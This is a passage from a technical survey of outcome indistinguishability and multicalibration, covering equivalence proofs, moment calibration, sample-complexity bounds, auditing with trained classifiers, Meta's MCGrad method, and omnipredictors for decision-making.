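Dwork and colleagues prove that oblivious OI and multicalibration are equivalent for statistics that linearise. To get multicalibration from OI, they turn each function $c$ into a distinguisher that answers 1 with probability

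$$\frac{1+c(i,\tilde\rho_i)\,r(o)}{2}$$

when it reads outcome $o$. Averaging over the outcome replaces $r(o)$ with the statistic, so the distinguisher is oblivious, and its advantage is exactly half the multicalibration error for $c$. Oblivious OI with tolerance $\varepsilon$ therefore gives multicalibration with tolerance $2\varepsilon$. Suppose that 40% of patients are over 65 and that their predicted mean is 0.3 when the true one is 0.4. With $c$ equal to 1 for these patients and 0 for everyone else, the multicalibration error is 0.04 and the advantage is 0.02.

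The converse uses the straight line again. The chance that $A$ answers 1 is an average over outcomes, so it is linear in the outcome's distribution. If $A$ is oblivious, this chance is also a function of the statistic alone, and the statistic is itself linear in the distribution. The function must therefore be a straight line, and for some numbers $a_i$ and $b_i$ that may depend on the record and the prediction,

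$$\Pr[A=1]=a_i+b_i\,\rho.$$

The advantage is then $|\mathbb{E}[b_i(\rho^*_i-\tilde\rho_i)]|$, which is the multicalibration error for the function $b$. When the statistic is the mean cost, $b_i$ is proportional to the difference between $A$'s chance of answering 1 when the cost is highest and its chance when the cost is zero. In the binary case, this difference is the factor $\delta(i)$ that determined how the algorithm shifted each prediction.

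For other statistics, this argument proves that $b$ exists but gives no formula for it. Dwork and colleagues recover $b$ by running $A$ on outcomes from a few known distributions and solving linear equations, which suggests that $b$ is not much harder to compute than $A$. They state that multicalibration with tolerance $\alpha$ gives oblivious OI with the same tolerance. However, their proof divides by a scale factor where the preceding equation multiplies by it, so in general the tolerance should include a constant that depends on how the statistic is scaled. For a mean scaled to run from 0 to 1, the slope is at most 1 and the stated bound holds.

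This equivalence does not cover threshold tests if we predict only the mean, but it does if we predict the probability of each of the $N$ possible costs. This list of probabilities is a statistic that linearises, every distinguisher is oblivious, and only one model has the predicted probabilities. Oblivious OI then becomes generative OI.

When outcomes have many possible values, extending the equivalence to multicalibration in its original form, with a separate condition for every predicted value, can require much larger models. A probability rounded to tenths has 11 possible values. A distribution over four possible outcomes, rounded the same way, has 286, and a distribution over ten has 92,378. In *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy*, Hu and Vadhan (2025) construct models that pass all distinguishers of limited size, including those that see the predicted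 distribution, and whose size is polynomial in the number of outcomes. They also show that calibration for each predicted distribution can require a size exponential in the number of outcomes, even with a single, very simple distinguisher.

### Variance and the predicted mean

*Moment Multicalibration for Uncertainty Estimation* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2020) had already shown how to multicalibrate the variance. The goal was prediction intervals that are meaningful for people in particular groups. A drug that brings blood pressure into the range from 70 to 80 for 95% of all patients may still raise the blood pressure of most patients with a certain family history.

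Their solution uses the fact that variances do average correctly among patients with the same mean, since the variance of the individual means is then zero. They therefore compare predictions with outcomes in cells of patients who belong to the same group and receive the same predicted mean and variance. In each cell, the actual mean and pooled variance must match the predictions. The true means and variances satisfy this condition, which also extends to higher central moments, the averages of $(y-\text{mean})^k$.

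Such predictions give intervals through Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the chance of landing far from the mean. If $m_k$ is the predicted $k$-th central moment and $k$ is even, the interval

$$\tilde\mu\pm\Bigl(\frac{m_k}{\delta}\Bigr)^{1/k}$$

contains the outcome for at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the patients in the cell, apart from small errors. Take a predicted mean of $30,000 and a standard deviation of $5,000. With $k=2$ and $\delta=0.1$, the interval extends about $15,800 to either side. With $k=4$, and a fourth moment like that of a normal distribution, it extends about $11,700. If the costs really were normal, $8,200 would be enough. The extra width is the price of assuming nothing about the distribution's shape. The guarantee holds for every group that is large enough, so patients can read the interval as an average over any of their groups.

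The condition is hard to achieve because the mean and the variance depend on each other. Once the means are fixed, $(y-\tilde\mu)^2$ is a number for each case, so the usual algorithm for multicalibrated means can learn to predict it. This gives correct variances only if the predicted means are right in every cell, but the cells change with the variance predictions. Jung and colleagues alternate between correcting the variances and correcting the means, and prove that this ends after a small number of rounds.

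Dwork and colleagues point to a simpler route that uses the first two raw moments, the averages of $y$ and $y^2$. Both linearise, so a predictor can multicalibrate the pair and derive the variance as the second moment minus the square of the mean. Within a cell where everyone has the same two predictions, this variance equals the pooled variance. *Defensive Generation* also works with raw moments, in the online setting.

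Both methods use the predicted mean, and Dwork and colleagues prove that something like this is necessary. They show that a predictor that gives everyone a variance of 0 and predicts no means satisfies existential OI, however uncertain the costs really are. Suppose we draw one cost for each patient from Nature's distribution and let the model always give that patient that cost. Each patient's cost is now certain, so every variance is 0, as predicted, but a random patient with the fixed cost is hard to tell apart from a random patient with a real cost. In a population of a million equally likely patients, some assignment of fixed costs keeps the advantage of every one of a million distinguishers below 0.003.

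The argument needs a population so large that the same individual rarely appears twice. Nobody could learn or store a table covering that many individuals, but existential OI requires only that the model exist. Having the predictor state a mean as well closes this loophole. If it claims a mean of $30,000 and a variance of 0, every model with these statistics must assign a cost of exactly $30,000, and a distinguisher that checks whether the cost is close to the predicted mean will detect the difference from real costs.

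### Statistics that do not linearise

Linearisation is sufficient for multicalibration but not necessary, as the median shows. If a third of patients always cost $100,000 and the others nothing, the average of the individual medians is about $33,000 but the pooled median is 0, so the median does not linearise. It does satisfy a weaker condition, since if two groups both have a median of $20,000, so does their union. Noarov and Roth prove in *The Scope of Multicalibration* (2023) that, under mild technical conditions, a continuous statistic can be multicalibrated if and only if pooling distributions with the same value of the statistic always preserves that value. The variance fails this condition because pooling two groups with variance 0 can give a group with variance 1/4.

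The same condition characterises the elicitable statistics, which are those that can be estimated by minimising an average loss. The mean minimises the average squared error and the median the average absolute error, but no loss can be used to estimate the variance alone. Insurers often use expected shortfall, the average cost of, say, the most expensive 5% of cases. Noarov and Roth show that expected shortfall cannot be multicalibrated by itself, but it can be multicalibrated together with the threshold that marks off those cases, much as the variance can with the mean.

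Oblivious OI is of no use for the median. If 80% of patients cost $20,000 and 20% have some other cost, the median is still $20,000, so an oblivious distinguisher has to treat the other cost exactly like $20,000. This holds for every cost, so the distinguisher has to ignore costs altogether. The natural test for a median outputs 1 when the cost is at most the predicted median, and for costs that vary continuously, every model with the predicted median passes it half the time. This test is a good distinguisher, but the 2022 definition of obliviousness excludes it.

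### One very large object

*Generative Models of Huge Objects* (Hu, Livni-Navon and Reingold, 2023) studies the case where Nature is one fixed object too large to read, such as the graph of all links on the web or a function $f^*$ that assigns 0 or 1 to each of $2^n$ records. The learner sees random entries of the object, and the model generates whole objects. If the model draws each entry of a function independently, using the probabilities of a multiaccurate predictor, no distinguisher in the class can tell the generated function from $f^*$ by reading a random entry. This guarantee is no-access OI for a deterministic Nature.

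Independent draws can get global facts wrong. If exactly 300,000 of a million patients will need surgery, drawing each patient's outcome with probability 0.3 typically misses this total by a few hundred. A distinguisher that reads random entries would not detect this error, but a hospital planning its operating theatres might want every simulated future to have the right total. Hu and colleagues call this requirement truthfulness. Their model divides the total between two halves of the population, divides each share again, and so on down a binary tree. Because errors in the estimated shares accumulate, the model stops dividing before it reaches single individuals. It assigns the remaining outcomes by solving a game between a player who places the remaining 1s and a player who looks for a distinguisher.

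They also treat functions whose outputs are strings of $n$ bits. Each outcome then has $2^n$ possible values, too many to list in a table of probabilities. Their model predicts each bit separately and draws the bits independently. The guarantee therefore covers only a very limited class of distinguishers, each of which checks a single bit on a set of records. If two bits always agree in Nature and each is 1 half the time, the model's bits agree only half the time. A distinguisher that compared them would have an advantage of 1/2, but the class excludes it.

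They also show that this kind of imitation has limits. The oracle-access distinguishers of 2020 could query the predictor. If distinguishers could instead query Nature's outcome on a record of their choice, a class with one distinguisher per record would force the model to match $f^*$ almost everywhere, which no efficient learner can do with exponentially many records. In some cases, a distinguisher substantially more complex than the model can also tell the model's outcomes from Nature's. Pseudorandom functions withstand both kinds of attack because they imitate true randomness, whereas the model here has to imitate an unknown object.

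### A batch guarantee for language models

All these algorithms require a search for distinguishers. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove a guarantee that needs no such search. The outcome is the next $k$ tokens (words or pieces of words) of a document drawn from a fixed distribution, given all the preceding text. A distinguisher reads the preceding text and the next $k$ tokens, which are either real or generated by the model. The model is a recurrent neural network, which reads text in order and keeps a set of internal values as its memory. Training minimises the average log loss, where the loss on each actual next token is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave it.

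Log loss and KL divergence differ only by a constant that depends on Nature, so the reweighting argument applies here. If a distinguisher has advantage $a$, we can lower the loss per token by at least $a^2/(4k)$ by swapping its answers if necessary, multiplying the probabilities of the continuations it accepts by $e^{-a}$, and rescaling. Cao and Vempala show that a slightly larger network can make this correction. So if the best network of the next size up improves the loss by less than $\varepsilon^2/(4k)$, no distinguisher within the size and time limits has an advantage above $\varepsilon$ against the smaller network.

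With an alphabet of $s$ tokens, the loss starts at no more than $\ln s$ and cannot fall below zero. Large improvements between neighbouring sizes can therefore happen at most $4k\ln s/\varepsilon^2$ times, which is about 22,000 for $k=10$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 256 characters. Picking a starting size at random from a list ten times as long gives a 90% chance that training two sizes is enough. The size needed is polynomial in $k$, $1/\varepsilon$ and the size of the distinguishers, and does not depend on document length.

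The theorem assumes that training finds the network with the lowest loss on the true distribution. Real training uses a finite sample and may stop at a worse network, and Cao and Vempala leave open how much data would be enough. The network may also need time exponential in $k$ to produce its tokens. Cao and Vempala expect this to be unavoidable for some distributions. One example is a collection of documents that each give a large number followed by its prime factors, which are easy to check but hard to find, as in Fortnow and Vohra's forecasting test.

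## Learning and checking the guarantee from data, 2020 to 2026

The construction algorithm learns about Nature only by measuring how often distinguishers output 1 on real cases. If the sample is too small, these measurements are unreliable, and a predictor can pass on the sample but fail on new cases. Measuring one distinguisher to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ cases. The algorithm may run for about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, so with a fresh sample in each round it needs about $1/\varepsilon^4$ cases, multiplied by the logarithm of the number of distinguishers. Dwork and colleagues proved a bound of this form. For a million distinguishers and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound is roughly 140,000 cases, ignoring constants.

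### How much data outcome indistinguishability needs

Lunjia Hu, Charlotte Peale and Omer Reingold worked out how much data no-access OI requires in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*. In the distribution-free version, the learner knows nothing about Nature's predictor and must succeed for every distribution of individuals. The number of distinguishers is then a poor guide to how much data is needed. For example, there are infinitely many distinguishers that output 1 when a patient is at least $a$ years old and died, one for each age $a$, but they are so similar that a modest sample is enough to measure them all.

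The sample size needed depends on the fat-shattering dimension of the class of distinguishers. When each distinguisher checks one group, this is the VC dimension, the largest number of individuals from whom the groups can pick out every possible subset. For example, if each group contains all patients above some age, the dimension is 1. The groups can include or exclude any single patient, but no group contains a 40-year-old without also containing a 60-year-old. Hu, Peale and Reingold proved that a sample size of this dimension multiplied by some power of $1/\varepsilon$ is enough, and that no learner can succeed with substantially fewer samples. With some modifications, the result extends to multicalibration.

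In the distribution-specific, realizable version, the learner knows the distribution of individuals and knows that $p^*$ belongs to some class $\mathcal{P}$ of predictors. The amount of data needed then depends on $\mathcal{P}$ and the distinguishers together. Suppose half of all patients have a harmless condition, and the learner knows that none of them will die. If the distinguishers can single out any subset of these patients but look at no others, the learner needs no data. If they can instead single out any subset of the other half, the learner must closely estimate the true probability of death for every patient there. The task is therefore trivial for one class of distinguishers and as hard as possible for the other, even though the two classes are equally complicated.

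Two predictors are close if no distinguisher in the class separates them with an advantage above $\varepsilon$. The metric entropy of $\mathcal{P}$ is the logarithm of the number of predictors needed so that every member of $\mathcal{P}$ is close to one of them, and it determines the sample size up to powers of $1/\varepsilon$. A second entropy counts distinguishers instead, treating two as close if they give nearly the same results on every predictor in $\mathcal{P}$. Hu, Peale and Reingold proved that this entropy determines the sample size equally well. Their algorithm uses the second entropy, because a learner that passes every distinguisher must in effect have estimated how often each one outputs 1 on real cases. The agreement between the two entropies is a variant of a conjecture about convex bodies that Albrecht Pietsch posed in 1972 and that was still open when they wrote.

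A third version, called agnostic, drops the assumption that $p^*$ belongs to $\mathcal{P}$ and asks the learner to do almost as well as the best predictor in $\mathcal{P}$. In this version, removing distinguishers can increase the data required by an arbitrarily large amount. The remaining distinguishers may have a much smaller advantage against the best predictor in $\mathcal{P}$, so the learner has to meet a stricter standard.

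Hu, Peale and Reingold see OI as a goal for learners who have too little data to estimate $p^*$ accurately. A self-driving car that misjudges 1% of road scenes may make all its mistakes on pedestrians and parked vehicles. If the distinguishers check for serious obstacles, a predictor with an average error of 0.2 and a distinguishing advantage of 0.01 can be preferable to one with 0.1 for both.

### The exact rate for multicalibration

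How the sample size needed for multicalibration depends on the allowed error $\varepsilon$ was unsettled until 2026. This error is the summed error from the discussion of the equivalence, taken for the group in which it is largest. In *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, Collina and colleagues (2026) proved that on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3}$ samples are necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors, when the number of groups may grow as a power of $1/\varepsilon$. Plain calibration takes only on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples, since the learner can estimate the overall average and predict it for everyone.

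A rough count explains the exponent. To keep rounding errors below 0.01, a predictor needs about 100 different values. Measuring the outcome rate to within 0.01 among cases with the same predicted value takes about 10,000 cases, so all 100 values take about a million, which is $0.01^{-3}$.

This count is a lower bound only if the learner cannot use fewer slices, so Collina and colleagues constructed populations in which it cannot. They arrange $m$ types of individual in a line, with $m$ close to $1/\varepsilon$. The true probabilities rise along the line in small steps, and the exact heights of the steps encode a hidden message. For any predicted value $v$, the types with a true probability above $v$ are those beyond some point on the line. A small number of groups, growing only with a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, can be combined to approximate all of these sets, so any predictor that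 is multicalibrated on these groups must be close enough to $p^*$ to reveal the message. To determine the height of one step, the learner has to distinguish probabilities as close as 0.50 and 0.51, which takes about $m^2$ cases per type and $m^3$ overall.

If the number of groups stays fixed as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the rate drops back to $\varepsilon^{-2}$. Three groups divide the population into at most eight cells, and the learner can predict the average in each. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ this takes about 80,000 cases instead of a million. With ten groups there may be 1,024 cells, and the method no longer reduces the number of cases needed.

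Earlier methods needed far more data. When their bounds are converted to the same measure, the original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues needs about $\varepsilon^{-7}$ cases, and several later ones need $\varepsilon^{-4}$. The method that reaches $\varepsilon^{-3}$ converts an online algorithm to the batch setting, and its predictor is randomised, so the same patient may receive a different score each time. Later in 2026, Georgy Noarov and Aaron Roth gave a deterministic predictor that needs about the same amount of data, according to Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*.

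The summed measure weights each group's average error by the group's size, so protecting small groups takes many cases. To rule out an average error of 0.1 in a group that makes up 5% of the population, we need $\varepsilon=0.005$, and $0.005^{-3}$ is 8 million cases.

### Several properties at once

The exponent grows when a predictor reports more than a mean. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) considers a hospital that predicts how long patients will stay. Two groups of patients may have the same average stay and variance, even though patients in one group are usually discharged on time but occasionally stay for months. To plan its beds, the hospital would also want to predict skewness, which measures this asymmetry. Variance is defined relative to the mean, and skewness relative to the mean and variance, so the hospital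 must calibrate all three together.

For $k$ linked properties, Lu and colleagues proved that the required sample size is of order $\varepsilon^{-(k+2)}$, up to logarithmic factors and under regularity conditions that their examples satisfy. With $1/\varepsilon$ values for each property there are $\varepsilon^{-k}$ combinations, and each combination needs about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ cases. Collina and colleagues showed that a single quantile requires a sample of the same order as a mean when the outcomes have a bounded density.

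| What the predictor reports | Cases needed | For ε = 0.1 | For ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mean, calibrated overall | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 100 | 10,000 |
| A mean, multicalibrated | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | 1,000 | 1 million |
| A mean and the mean absolute deviation, multicalibrated | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | 10,000 | 100 million |
| A mean, variance and skewness, multicalibrated | $\varepsilon^{-5}$ | 100,000 | 10 billion |

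The numbers leave out constants and logarithms, so they show how fast the cost grows and not how many patients a hospital should recruit.

### Too many groups to list

The algorithms that reach $\varepsilon^{-3}$ go through the groups one by one. That is feasible for the 438,480 groups defined by four of 30 yes-or-no features, but not for all groups that a moderately sized decision tree can describe. Practitioners search such classes with ordinary training methods. Okoroafor models this with an oracle for empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given a list of cases with positive and negative weights, the oracle returns the group in the class with the largest weighted sum. If the weights are the differences between outcomes and predictions, this is the group whose predictions are furthest off in total.

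Okoroafor gives an algorithm that uses the class only through such an oracle and needs about $d/\varepsilon^3$ cases, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class. Earlier algorithms of this kind needed at least $\varepsilon^{-7}$. A learner with unlimited computation needs only about $\varepsilon^{-3}+d\varepsilon^{-2}$. For $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 11,000 cases, compared with 100,000 for Okoroafor's algorithm. When $d$ lies between about $1/\varepsilon$ and some power of $1/\varepsilon$, every algorithm that makes a polynomial number of calls to the oracle needs the extra cases. The proof uses classes with hidden parameters, so a method that exploits the known structure of a particular class might still need fewer.

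The algorithm is polynomial but far from practical. Its bound on the number of calls is of order $d/\varepsilon^6$, which is 100 million in this example, and each call is a training run.

### Checking a predictor that someone else trained

Okoroafor proved that estimating a finished predictor's multicalibration error, as a regulator might want to do, can be computationally harder than learning a multicalibrated predictor from scratch. For some classes, the oracle runs in time proportional to the size of its input, so the algorithm above learns efficiently. But no efficient algorithm can estimate the error of an arbitrary predictor for these classes, even to within a small constant factor, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm.

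The difficulty comes from the absolute values in the sum, which force the auditor to consider every pattern of which predictions are too high and which are too low. For a fixed pattern, one oracle call finds the worst group, but a predictor with a hundred values has more than $10^{30}$ patterns. Learning avoids this problem because the algorithm chooses its own predictor and can build it to have small error.

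The auditor can partly avoid this problem by checking swap multicalibration instead, a condition much like the strict multicalibration described earlier. It lets the worst group differ from one predicted value to the next, so the auditor can treat each value separately, with two calls for each, or 200 calls for a hundred values. The swap error is never smaller than the ordinary error, so a small swap error shows that the predictor is multicalibrated, but a large one is inconclusive because the ordinary error may still be small. For predictors with about $1/\varepsilon$ values, this check takes about $d/\varepsilon^3$ cases, as many as learning does.

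### Training a classifier as the distinguisher

In practice an auditor can look for a distinguisher by training one. The auditor takes real cases that played no part in training the predictor, draws a simulated outcome for each of them, and trains an ordinary classifier on part of the data to tell real outcomes from simulated ones. The remaining cases show how well it works. If the classifier answers "simulated" with probability $s$ on simulated cases and $r$ on real ones, and there are equally many of both, then

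$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac12\,s+\tfrac12\,(1-r)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,(s-r).$$

The advantage is twice the accuracy minus one, so a classifier that is right 53% of the time has an advantage of 0.06. With 10,000 independent test cases, a classifier that only guesses will usually score between 49% and 51%.

Chen and Lei (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, turned this procedure into a statistical test for predictors with any number of possible outcomes. They measure the distinguisher by its area under the ROC curve (AUC) instead of its accuracy. The AUC is the probability that the distinguisher rates a random simulated case as more likely to be simulated than a random real one, and it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The separation $\rho$ is the AUC of the best possible distinguisher minus 0.5, and the largest advantage that any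 distinguisher can have lies between $2\rho$ and $4\rho$.

Every real predictor has some error, so a test for perfection would reject them all given enough data. Chen and Lei instead test whether $\rho$ exceeds a tolerance, and report the smallest tolerance that the data do not reject, which is a 95% lower confidence bound on $\rho$. A poor distinguisher makes the test more likely to miss faults, but does not make it reject good predictors too often, because no trained distinguisher has a higher AUC than the best possible one.

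Simulations with 200 features and 1,000 to 3,000 cases are consistent with this. When the predictor was exactly right, the two versions of the test rejected it in 3.6% to 5.4% of 500 runs, close to the intended 5%. One version splits the data in half. The other reuses the data by training the distinguisher on four fifths and testing it on the remaining fifth, with each fifth used once for testing, and it detected faults more often. When only five of the 200 features affected the outcome, a distinguisher designed for few relevant features clearly beat two general-purpose ones.

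Chen and Lei then trained three predictors on 10,000 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothes), and tested them on each dataset's other 60,000.

| Predictor | Accuracy, digits | Bound on ρ, digits | Accuracy, clothes | Bound on ρ, clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| Random forest | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.070 |
| XGBoost | 0.95 | 0.014 | 0.87 | 0.021 |

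The random forest and XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, classify digits equally accurately. But the forest's probabilities are much easier to distinguish from reality, so XGBoost is the better choice for anyone who relies on predicted probabilities. The distinguisher was also an XGBoost model, however, and may have trouble finding errors that its own kind of model makes, which could partly explain the low bounds for XGBoost.

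### Real and generated images

Rafi, Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images*, applied the classifier test to image generators. A generator produces the whole image, whereas in OI a model adds an outcome to a fixed record. To test whether generated images would pass if small flaws were ignored, they blurred, shrank or cropped both real and generated images and trained new classifiers for each alteration. For human faces, they used 70,000 photographs and 70,000 generated images from each of three models, and reported the best result from several classifiers.

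| Alteration of the face images | StyleGAN2 | VD-VAE | Latent diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels | 99.8% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| Shrunk to 16 × 16 | 86.2% | 91.9% | 73.7% |
| Shrunk to 4 × 4 | 58.4% | 69.3% | 58.1% |
| Shrunk to a single pixel | 52.6% | 57.0% | 54.7% |
| Only the positions of 68 facial landmarks | 78.3% | 76.5% | 75.0% |

Accuracy came close to 50% only when almost nothing of the face was left. With more varied pictures, classifiers that saw only one pixel of each image could still tell ImageNet images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 images with 68.6% accuracy. All the generators date from 2023 or earlier, so the numbers do not apply to current ones.

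High accuracy proves that the two sets of images differ, but the generator may not be the cause. A classifier will use any difference it can detect, including one in how the files were selected, resized or saved. The single-pixel result means that the sets differ in overall colour or brightness, which could come from the generator or from the choice of pictures.

An accuracy near 50% is much weaker evidence, because another classifier, or the same one with more data, might succeed. Rafi and colleagues reduced this risk, but did not eliminate it, by training several networks and checking that they could detect very slight changes to real images. For example, the networks separated digits with a barely visible blur from untouched ones more than 90% of the time. In the earlier example with the two hidden halves, no classifier that anyone could train will distinguish real outcomes from outcomes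 drawn using the constant prediction of 1/2.

Rafi and colleagues point out a further gap that would remain even with an unlimited supply of classifiers. If a generator copied its real images with tiny changes, no classifier that looks at one image at a time could reliably tell the copies from real images, although the generator would have produced nothing new. A distinguisher that could compare the generated images with the originals would immediately detect the copying.

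If a search finds no distinguisher, this supports the predictor's OI only against distinguishers that the training method could have found, within a tolerance determined by the size of the test set. A successful search is more useful because it proves that the predictor has a fault, and the construction algorithm can use the distinguisher to correct it.

### Does multicalibration help in practice?

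Ordinary training already removes some of the errors that multicalibration targets. If a model underestimates smokers' risk, raising its predictions for them lowers its loss, so training will tend to make this correction if the model is sufficiently flexible. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) examined how much error is left to correct. They ran 40,000 experiments on eight datasets with ten kinds of model, from simple decision trees to language models with 90 million parameters. Correcting a model after training requires separate data, so to make the comparison fair, they added those data to the uncorrected models' training sets. Their first finding was that models with good overall calibration tend to be fairly well multicalibrated without any correction.

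Jin, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, found the same on one of their datasets, where the uncorrected model left little room for improvement. On every other dataset, the uncorrected model had a higher error than the corrected ones. They conclude that correction is generally necessary, even if some models do not need it.

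*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Meta uses on hundreds of its models. The method uses gradient-boosted trees, which are small decision trees added one after another, each reducing the remaining errors. MCGrad gives the trees the model's current prediction as an extra feature. A tree can then split on the prediction as well as on features such as age or country, and so find a range of predictions within a group where the model is off. Users choose the features that matter and do not have to list the groups. Correcting the predictions moves people into other ranges, so MCGrad repeats the process until the loss on held-out data stops improving.

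Tax and colleagues compared it with other methods on 11 public datasets, starting from a logistic regression each time. For each group, they found the range of predictions with the largest gap between outcomes and predictions, and divided that gap by its standard error. Their measure is the largest result across groups. They computed it for a very large collection of automatically generated groups and for a few groups that earlier researchers had chosen.

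| Method | Average reduction in error, generated groups | Average reduction in error, chosen groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| One round of trees on listed groups (2025) | 11.9% | 51% |
| Original multicalibration algorithm (2017) | 1.4% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression, which corrects only overall calibration | 9.6% | 16% |

On the chosen groups, MCGrad has only a small advantage over the method of Jin and colleagues, in the second row, and it was the best method on only five of the 11 datasets. However, the one-round method and the original multicalibration algorithm worked directly with these groups, while MCGrad used only the underlying features. Starting from a logistic regression probably makes all the tree-based methods look better than they are. Logistic regression misses many patterns that trees can capture, so part of the gain may come from replacing a weak model with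 a better one.

The results from Meta's systems avoid this problem, because many of the original models already used boosted trees. On one platform, Tax and colleagues ran live experiments with 27 models, and MCGrad did significantly better than the existing calibration method on 24 of them. On a second platform, it reduced log loss for 88.7% of 120 models and expected calibration error for 86%. The median gain in log loss was only 1.4%, while the median calibration error fell by more than half. These measures cover all cases together, so they don't show how much calibration improved within groups.

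In a second round with 65 models, calibration error rose by 26% or more in the worst tenth of the models. Tax and colleagues inspected a sample of the failures and traced most of them to engineers' mistakes, such as using training and test data from clearly different populations. The theoretical guarantee doesn't apply when the populations differ, because it assumes that past and future cases come from the same distribution.

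Each round changes a feature that the next one uses, so the process might not settle down. Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026) proved that it converges in *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*. Over $T$ rounds, the smallest change between successive predictions shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$, and the multicalibration error on the training data shrinks with it, down to a floor that depends on how well each round fits its trees. They also bound the error on new cases by a quantity of order $(p/n)^{1/6}$, where $n$ is the number of cases and $p$ the number of functions that the trees can combine. Halving this bound takes 64 times as much data, and they do not claim that it is the best possible. The bound also requires functions that vary smoothly with the prediction, whereas ordinary decision trees jump at every split.

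In their experiments on five datasets, training error kept falling with more rounds, but held-out error often fell and then rose again, by up to a third on the smaller datasets. With the standard version of the method, held-out error reached its lowest point within two rounds on the three datasets with at most 2,000 cases, and around the sixth round on the two with more than 20,000. On four census datasets with 600,000 to 3.2 million cases, MCGrad's own stopping rule gave 20 to 35 rounds.

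## What the guarantee gives to decisions, 2021 to 2026

People mostly want predicted probabilities for making decisions, and the same probability can call for different decisions. A hospital with a cheap drug should start treating patients at a lower predicted risk than a hospital with an expensive one. A developer who sells one risk score to both may not know either hospital's costs. OI helps because a distinguisher can calculate the loss from a decision, given the outcome.

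This example reuses the four equally common types of patient from the discussion of the equivalence, and the smoking predictor, which gives smokers a risk of 0.7 and non-smokers a risk of 0.3. The true risks are 0.9 for men who smoke, 0.1 for men who do not, and 0.5 for all women. Outcome 1 now means that the patient already has an infection, so treatment cannot change the outcome. An untreated infection costs $10,000. Treatment costs $2,000 at Eastside hospital and $6,000 at Westside hospital, whether or not the patient is infected.

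Leaving a patient with risk $p$ untreated costs $10,000 × $p$ on average, so Eastside should treat above a risk of 0.2 and Westside above 0.6. In general, a loss function $\ell(o,a)$ gives the cost of action $a$ when the outcome is $o$, and $k_\ell(p)$ is the action with the lowest expected loss when the outcome is 1 with probability $p$.

### Why the predictions are safe to act on

Suppose a hospital considers ignoring the score and following a benchmark rule $h$, which gives each individual an action $h(i)$. Its extra loss on a case with outcome $o$ and prediction $v$ would be

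$$u(i,o,v)=\ell(o,h(i))-\ell(o,k_\ell(v)).$$

If a distinguisher that measures $u$ has an advantage of at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[u(i,\tilde o_i,\tilde p_i)]&\ge 0,\\
\mathbb{E}[u(i,o^*_i,\tilde p_i)]&\ge \mathbb{E}[u(i,\tilde o_i,\tilde p_i)]-\varepsilon,\\
\mathbb{E}[\ell(o^*_i,k_\ell(\tilde p_i))]&\le \mathbb{E}[\ell(o^*_i,h(i))]+\varepsilon.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because simulated outcomes have the predicted probabilities, so no rule can beat acting on the predictions when outcomes are simulated. The second line is the OI condition, and the third combines the other two. In reality, therefore, acting on the predictions costs at most $\varepsilon$ more than following the rule. The distinguisher here outputs an amount of money instead of 0 or 1, and its advantage is the gap between its average outputs on real and simulated outcomes.

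The average cost per patient at the two hospitals is as follows.

| Rule | Eastside, simulated | Eastside, real | Westside, simulated | Westside, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the score | $2,000 | $2,000 | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| Treat everyone | $2,000 | $2,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Treat nobody | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Treat smokers | $2,500 | $2,500 | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| Treat men | $3,500 | $3,500 | $5,500 | $5,500 |
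| Treat men who smoke | $3,750 | $3,250 | $4,750 | $4,250 |

Following the score means treating everyone at Eastside and smokers at Westside. Simulated and real costs agree exactly for every rule except the last, so $\varepsilon$ is zero for those rules and neither hospital can do better by switching to any of them.

The smoking predictor is inaccurate for men who smoke, and the error shows up with the last rule. At Westside, this rule costs $250 more than the score in the simulation but $250 less in reality, so its distinguisher has an advantage of $500. Westside would save money by using the rule instead of the score. At Eastside, the distinguisher also has an advantage of $500, but the score is still far cheaper than the rule.

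### One predictor for many losses

*Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) made this kind of guarantee into a learning goal. Given a collection of losses $\mathcal{L}$ and a class of benchmark rules $\mathcal{H}$, a predictor is an $(\mathcal{L},\mathcal{H},\varepsilon)$-omnipredictor if the third line above holds for every loss in $\mathcal{L}$ and every rule in $\mathcal{H}$. Each hospital then does nearly as well as the best rule in $\mathcal{H}$ for its own costs, and it needs no further data because $k_\ell$ depends only on the loss.

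The motivating example is a test for a heart condition, which might guide advice to take a daily aspirin or the much riskier decision to insert a catheter into the heart. Treatments not yet invented will have other loss functions. The usual method is to train a new classifier for each loss function.

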